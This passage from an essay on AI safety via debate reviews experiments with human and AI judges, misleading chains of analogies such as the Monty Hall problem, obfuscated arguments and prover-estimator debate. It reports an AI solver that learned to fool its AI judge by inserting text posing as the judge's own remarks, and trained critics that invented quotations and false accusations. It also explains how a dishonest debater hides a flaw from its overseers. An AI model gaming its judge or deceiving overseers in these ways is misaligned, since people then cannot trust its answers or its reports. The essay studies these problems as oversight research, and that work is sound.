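The mainstream judges' results also show that an honest debater corrects fewer judges when there is an opponent. A single adviser arguing for the right answer changed a mistaken judge's mind 77.5 per cent of the time, whereas about 43 per cent of judges who started out wrong ended up right after a debate. But a single adviser arguing for a wrong answer misled about 60 per cent of the judges who had been right, while debate misled only about 13 per cent. Classroom trials resemble the situation with a single honest adviser,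 since nobody there argues for the misconception with a teacher's skill. A chain that does well in a lesson may therefore do noticeably worse in a debate.

Carro and colleagues used 10 scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about. They had about half the judges start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific claim, such as what American policy on supersonic flight was in the 1970s. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent over the debate. Among judges who talked to a single adviser, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

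The gain is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks, because judges who simply guessed between the two answers would have gone from 41.3% to about 50%. The final scores after debate and consultancy differ by 9 points. Judging from the percentages, the groups probably had only about 92 and 80 people, so that difference could easily be chance.

In another condition, Carro and colleagues tested judges on a different claim from the one debated. This resembles asking a student about a rope after a lesson on tables. The judges scored 58.4 per cent, which was not significantly better than guessing.

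AI judges often did worse. Carro and colleagues instructed some of them to hold a false belief. After reading a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 went from 13.1 per cent correct to 8.1 among these judges, and GPT-5.2 from 16.7 to 5.6, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5 to 20.2. The models may have been following the instruction to hold a belief, which is different from finding something obvious, so their resistance to correction is weak evidence about people who can't believe that a table pushes up on a book.

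The debaters' own beliefs may matter too. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued more persuasively for positions they already held, which would favour the truth when models know the right answer and people don't. The judge was an AI model, and the paper suggests measuring judges' prior beliefs in future work.

Nobody seems to have tested bridging analogies in AI debate. The debaters in Rahman and colleagues' study argued from evidence, and neither that study nor Carro and colleagues' compared debaters who used a chain of analogies with debaters who didn't. The topics in these studies would not have suited such a test very well either. For example, a judge who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed lacks a fact that an intuition about a simpler case can't supply.

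Irving and colleagues suggested testing whether longer debates reduce bias on a subject where people judging alone tend to be biased. The Monty Hall problem would suit this test. Judges who had never heard of it could read debates in which the honest side used the chain of doors, Wilcox's imagined games or a plain statement of the odds, while the other side argued that the odds are even. Some judges would answer questions from the debaters, and others would only read. Afterwards, all the judges would estimate the chance of winning by switching, both in the original game and in one where the host opens doors at random. A judge who answered two-thirds for both would have been persuaded of the right answer for the original game without understanding it.

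## Whether an opposing debater can expose a misleading chain

A debater defending a false answer can use a chain of analogies too, and in a debate the opponent has a reason to attack it. The case for expecting debate to favour sound chains rests on four claims:

1. A chain that leads to a false conclusion goes wrong somewhere.
2. The opponent can find where.
3. The opponent can explain the mistake to the judge.
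4. The judge then gives it enough weight.

If all four hold, misleading chains lose debates, and AI systems trained by debate should learn to stop using them.

### Where a misleading chain goes wrong

A chain of deductions that reaches a false conclusion must have either a false starting point or an invalid step. But the steps in a chain of analogies rest on likeness, which comes in degrees. If a chain has 20 independent steps, each with a 97 per cent chance of carrying the conclusion over to the next case, the chance that all of them hold is about 54 per cent.

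An opponent who attacks any one of these steps will probably be wrong, and a judge who checks the step will side with the debater who presented the chain. The better objection is that small doubts about each of the 20 steps add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

The opponent can sometimes trace the error to a single step by insisting on a question that has a definite answer in every case, such as "Does it need a push?" rather than "Is the spacecraft like the puck?" If the answer is yes for the box and no for the spacecraft, it must change at some step, and that step is the faulty one. This doesn't work for a vague question, such as whether anyone can see a board bend.

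A chain can also have no faulty step at all, because the mistake is in the starting case.

### A host who opens doors at random

In the Monty Hall problem, a debater can argue that anyone would switch with 100 doors, and so should switch with 10 and with 3. This chain sounds just as convincing when the host opens doors at random and happens to reveal only goats, but switching then wins only half the time.

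Rosenthal (2008), in *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl*, gives a rule that shows why. If several possibilities start out equally likely, their probabilities after an event are proportional to how likely each one made that event.

Suppose there are *n* doors, you picked door 1, and door 2 is the only other door still closed. A host who opens doors at random had a 1/(*n* − 1) chance of leaving door 2 closed whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2, so the odds are even, however many doors there are. A host who knows where the car is will always leave door 2 closed when the car is behind it, which makes the odds *n* − 1 to 1 in favour of switching.

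| Doors | Switching wins if the host knows | Switching wins if a random host reveals only goats | How often a random host reveals only goats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 2% |
| 10 | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| 3 | 67% | 50% | 67% |

With a random host, the odds are even in all three games, so each step of the chain is sound and the error is in the judge's intuition about the 100 doors. The debater could instead start from the standard 100-door game, which judges tend to get right, then make the host open doors at random, then reduce the number of doors. The judge's intuition about the starting case would then be correct, and the error would be in the first step, which assumes that the odds stay the same when the host chooses at random.

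In either version, the opponent has to point out that the advantage of switching depends on the host knowing where the car is. A host who knows avoids opening the car's door, so the one door they leave closed among the other 99 probably hides the car. If the host opens doors at random and happens not to reveal the car, that door is no more likely to hide it than the contestant's own.

The last column of the table helps to show this. With 100 doors, a random host nearly always reveals the car, but can't if the contestant has already picked it. Seeing 98 goats is therefore strong evidence that the first pick was right, and raises its probability from 1 per cent to 50 per cent.

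Judges may resist this if they have learned that opening a door doesn't change the first pick's one-in-three chance. Rosenthal calls this solution to the standard game "shaky" because it fails when the host opens a door by accident. Saenen and colleagues find that people make mistakes partly because they don't consider how the host's choice depends on where the car is, so many judges won't think of it without help.

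The opponent must also make sure everyone is discussing the same game. Pynes argues in *If Monty Hall Falls or Crawls* that the banana-peel game, as Rosenthal words it, is logically equivalent to the standard one, and offers a reworded version in which the odds are even. To avoid this dispute, the opponent should get the judge to agree at the start that the host could have revealed the car.

The opponent has one advantage, because most people first think that two closed doors mean even odds, which is correct here. The hardest judge to convince may be one who has learned the answer to the standard problem and assumes it applies.

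### Ways to reply

The opponent's quickest reply is to challenge one step. For example, the opponent can answer the chain from the box to the spacecraft by pointing out that the spacecraft, unlike the puck, has no drag to overcome. If the debater then adds pucks with less and less drag, the opponent has to explain each time that the new puck still has some, and the judge may lose patience before the debater stops adding them.

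An opponent can also expose that chain by asking whether the key quantity stays the same at each step, but this doesn't work on the random-host chain, where the chance of winning by switching is 50 per cent throughout. If the debater starts from the standard game instead, the chance falls from 99 per cent to 50 when the host no longer knows where the prize is, but a judge who could see that wouldn't need the opponent's help. It is more useful to ask what causes the result in the starting case and whether that cause is still present in the next one.

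The opponent can also build a rival chain from another correct intuition. For example, if two contestants pick different doors at random out of 100, and the other 98 then open to show goats, neither contestant has a reason to swap, because both are in the same position. The odds are the same if, instead of a second contestant, a host picks at random which other door to leave closed.

This starting case relies on symmetry, the same feature that made the carts with a spring between them a brittle anchor. Here the brittleness is useful because the judge's intuition ought to change if the host knows where the car is, since the two doors are then no longer equivalent.

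A rival chain leaves the judge with two convincing arguments for opposite conclusions, so the opponent still has to say what is wrong with the original chain. In this example, the case with two contestants makes the judge doubt the conclusion, and the point about the host's knowledge explains the mistake.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

The chain of doors is short enough for an opponent to examine every step. Flaws are much harder to find in long arguments, and even in a short chain experts can miss them. Some experts, for example, compared a spring to a bending rod and never noticed that the comparison implies the coils would stretch unevenly.

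*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people on physics questions before human judges. A dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step was at fault. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody has published. A quick test proves that it has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater who says it has none can split the claim in two: there is no prime factor below some number X, and none above it. The opponent knows that at least one half is false but can't tell which. If they could always tell, they could keep halving the range and find a factor after about a thousand choices.

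Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one proves little. The flawed arguments about physics were more troubling because they looked just like honest ones. A judge can't solve this by trusting anyone who says there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument.

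In their recipe for such an argument, the debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if it is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then repeats this many times. If the answer is wrong, about half the claims will be false, which gives the debater many false claims to build on.

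Debaters often can't write out the whole argument for the judge to check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system's reasoning can be short in the system's own terms but far too long in a form that a person could check. Debaters therefore have to show the judge only part of the argument, and may never reach the part with the error.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate in which the opponent doesn't have to locate the error. One system, the prover, defends an answer, while the other, the estimator, only gives probabilities.

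1. The prover breaks the answer into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for which of the claims are true.
3. The prover picks one claim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover breaks that claim down in turn, and they continue until they reach something a person can judge directly.

The prover gains if the estimator's next probabilities, or the person's final judgement, show an error in the direction the prover predicted.

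Suppose the prover makes ten claims, exactly one is false, and neither system knows which. The estimator can conclude that one must be false and assign each a 10 per cent chance of being false. That is enough to reject the prover's answer. The prover then has to find a badly wrong probability, but whichever claim it picks is probably true, in which case the estimator is off by only 0.1. If the prover uses the same tactic in the next round, the error shrinks to 0.01. The prover therefore gains little from hiding a flaw that it can't find either.

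For an honest prover to win, the proof needs two assumptions. The prover must be able to answer every smaller claim correctly, and the argument must be *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the claims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. More exactly, if each claim has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a chance

*ρε*

of changing, where *ρ* is a number that measures how fragile the argument is.

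Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies found effective. Suppose 8 of 12 studies are favourable. Overturning 2 of the 8 removes the majority. If we choose the 2 at random, each favourable study has a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong, and the conclusion is certain to change, so *ρ* is 4. It would still be 4 with 1,200 studies in the same proportions.

A chain that needs every step is more fragile. If ten steps each have a 1 per cent chance of failing and no two ever fail together, the whole chain has a 10 per cent chance of failing, so *ρ* is 10. In general it equals the number of steps. This matters because the proof guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only

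1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹,

where *d* is the number of levels of smaller claims. With two levels, that is 1/64 for the drug studies and 1/1,000 for the ten-step chain. A reward that small gives a system in training little to learn from.

The estimator can defeat a false argument whether or not it is stable, but the prover can also lose with a sound but unstable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this tradeoff by arguing that people should be suspicious of arguments that depend very precisely on many imprecise claims.

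The result also holds only on average over many questions, not for every debate. The bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of claims at each level. That factor is 512 for three claims but about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its procedure for constructing one requires knowing the right answers. A corrected version from July 2026 revises the main theorem because the original definition of stability was wrong.

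### Applying this to analogies

Prover-estimator debate assumes a fixed rule for working out the answer once the smaller claims are settled, but analogies don't supply one. For example, a flexible board can be like a table in many ways, but that doesn't establish whether the table pushes up on a book.

Debaters could replace the analogy with factual claims: the board bends under the book, bent things push back, and the table bends too. This gives the argument a rule, but the judge may reject the last claim, as Adam did when he thought of the table as rigid. The proof assumes that the person's final judgement is correct, so it does not protect against a mistaken intuition at that point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human errors to other methods.

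The idea of stability does carry over as advice to use several separate analogies, each strong enough to support the conclusion alone, instead of one long chain. This is safer because the conclusion fails only if every analogy fails. In that case *ρ* is 1. However, it is difficult to find analogies that are strong enough alone.

Two rules that Barnes and Christiano developed for other problems seem better suited to analogies. One lets the opponent dispute whether the smaller answers, taken together, support the conclusion. This would help against a chain that is misleading overall even though each comparison in it is fair.

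The other rule is a form of cross-examination. The organisers save a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can question the copy later. The copy has no information about which part of the argument the debate has moved on to, so it can't adjust the statement's meaning to fit that part.

Suppose a debater starts from the standard game with 100 doors and later applies the conclusion to a host who opens doors at random. The opponent could ask the earlier copy whether switching would still be better if the host had opened the doors blindly. If the copy answers no, it concedes that the host's knowledge matters, so the conclusion doesn't carry over to the random host. If it answers yes, the opponent can refute it by counting the games that switching wins and loses.

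### Does criticism help judges?

Recent experiments suggest that a critic can help a judge reject wrong answers, though not every judge uses the help. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had AI systems solve programming problems and logic puzzles, and had weaker AI judges decide whether the solutions were right. The judge heard only from the solver in some runs, and in others also heard from a critic, who could agree or disagree.

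The critic improved judging in three of the five pairs of models tested, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to spotting right and wrong solutions. It made no measurable difference in the other two. In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent of those with a critic. With a critic, it tended to summarise the disagreement instead of settling it.

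Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Further rounds of rebuttal changed few verdicts and did not measurably change the score. In an early test, letting the judge ask questions between rounds had no significant effect either. An opponent facing a misleading chain should therefore make its decisive objection in its first statement, at least with judges like these.

Rebuttals mattered more in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding it when a weaker AI judge accepted its answers. Without a critic, the solver learned to get wrong answers accepted, for example by adding remarks written as if they came from the judge. Training a critic alongside the solver kept the judge accurate for longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with the critic, 72.6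 per cent without it, and 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded only correct answers.

When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic learned to invent quotations and falsely accuse the solver of misreading the question, and the judge often accepted these claims. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more accurate but made no difference with the stronger judge.

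The two studies may disagree about rebuttals because Elasky and colleagues used models they had not trained to win debates, and their critics seldom invented objections. A reply is most valuable when the criticism is false, and critics trained to win have more reason to make false criticisms. The same would apply to analogies, since an opponent can also attack a sound chain by inventing a difference that doesn't matter.

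Kenton and colleagues also found that spotting an error is easier to learn than convincing a judge of it. Using the right answers, they trained one model to classify solutions as correct or incorrect, and it became accurate. When they instead rewarded the model for getting the judge to reach the true verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was hard to persuade or that its decisions were too noisy to learn from. Critics also needed a word limit, because without one they won almost every time by writing more. But a limit of 150 words or fewer leaves little room to explain a subtle mistake.

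Human judges can be misled in debates with rebuttals too. In Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people each read a debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to include fallacies, jargon, extra length or an early emphasis on favourable information. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. On average, the changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side. Fallacies alone moved them 7.1 points, but this could be chance because few people saw each kind of change.

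The result shows that bad arguments can still sway judges in a debate, but it is weak evidence about what a good opponent could do. Liu and colleagues left the other side's speeches unchanged, so nobody pointed out the fallacies they had added. They also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, which probably made the effect larger than for a typical bad argument.

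There is better evidence that an opponent restrains a judge's confidence. In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 debates, mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after hearing the arguments became 20.0 per cent more confident with a single adviser, but only 9.9 per cent more confident with two opposing ones.

Some judges may find an argument between opponents harder to use than an account of where they agree. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3 per cent better with the collaborative format, while two stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 per cent worse. In the random-host case, the advisers could agree on the number of doors and what the host revealed, so the judge would only have to consider whether it matters that the host didn't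 know where the car was.
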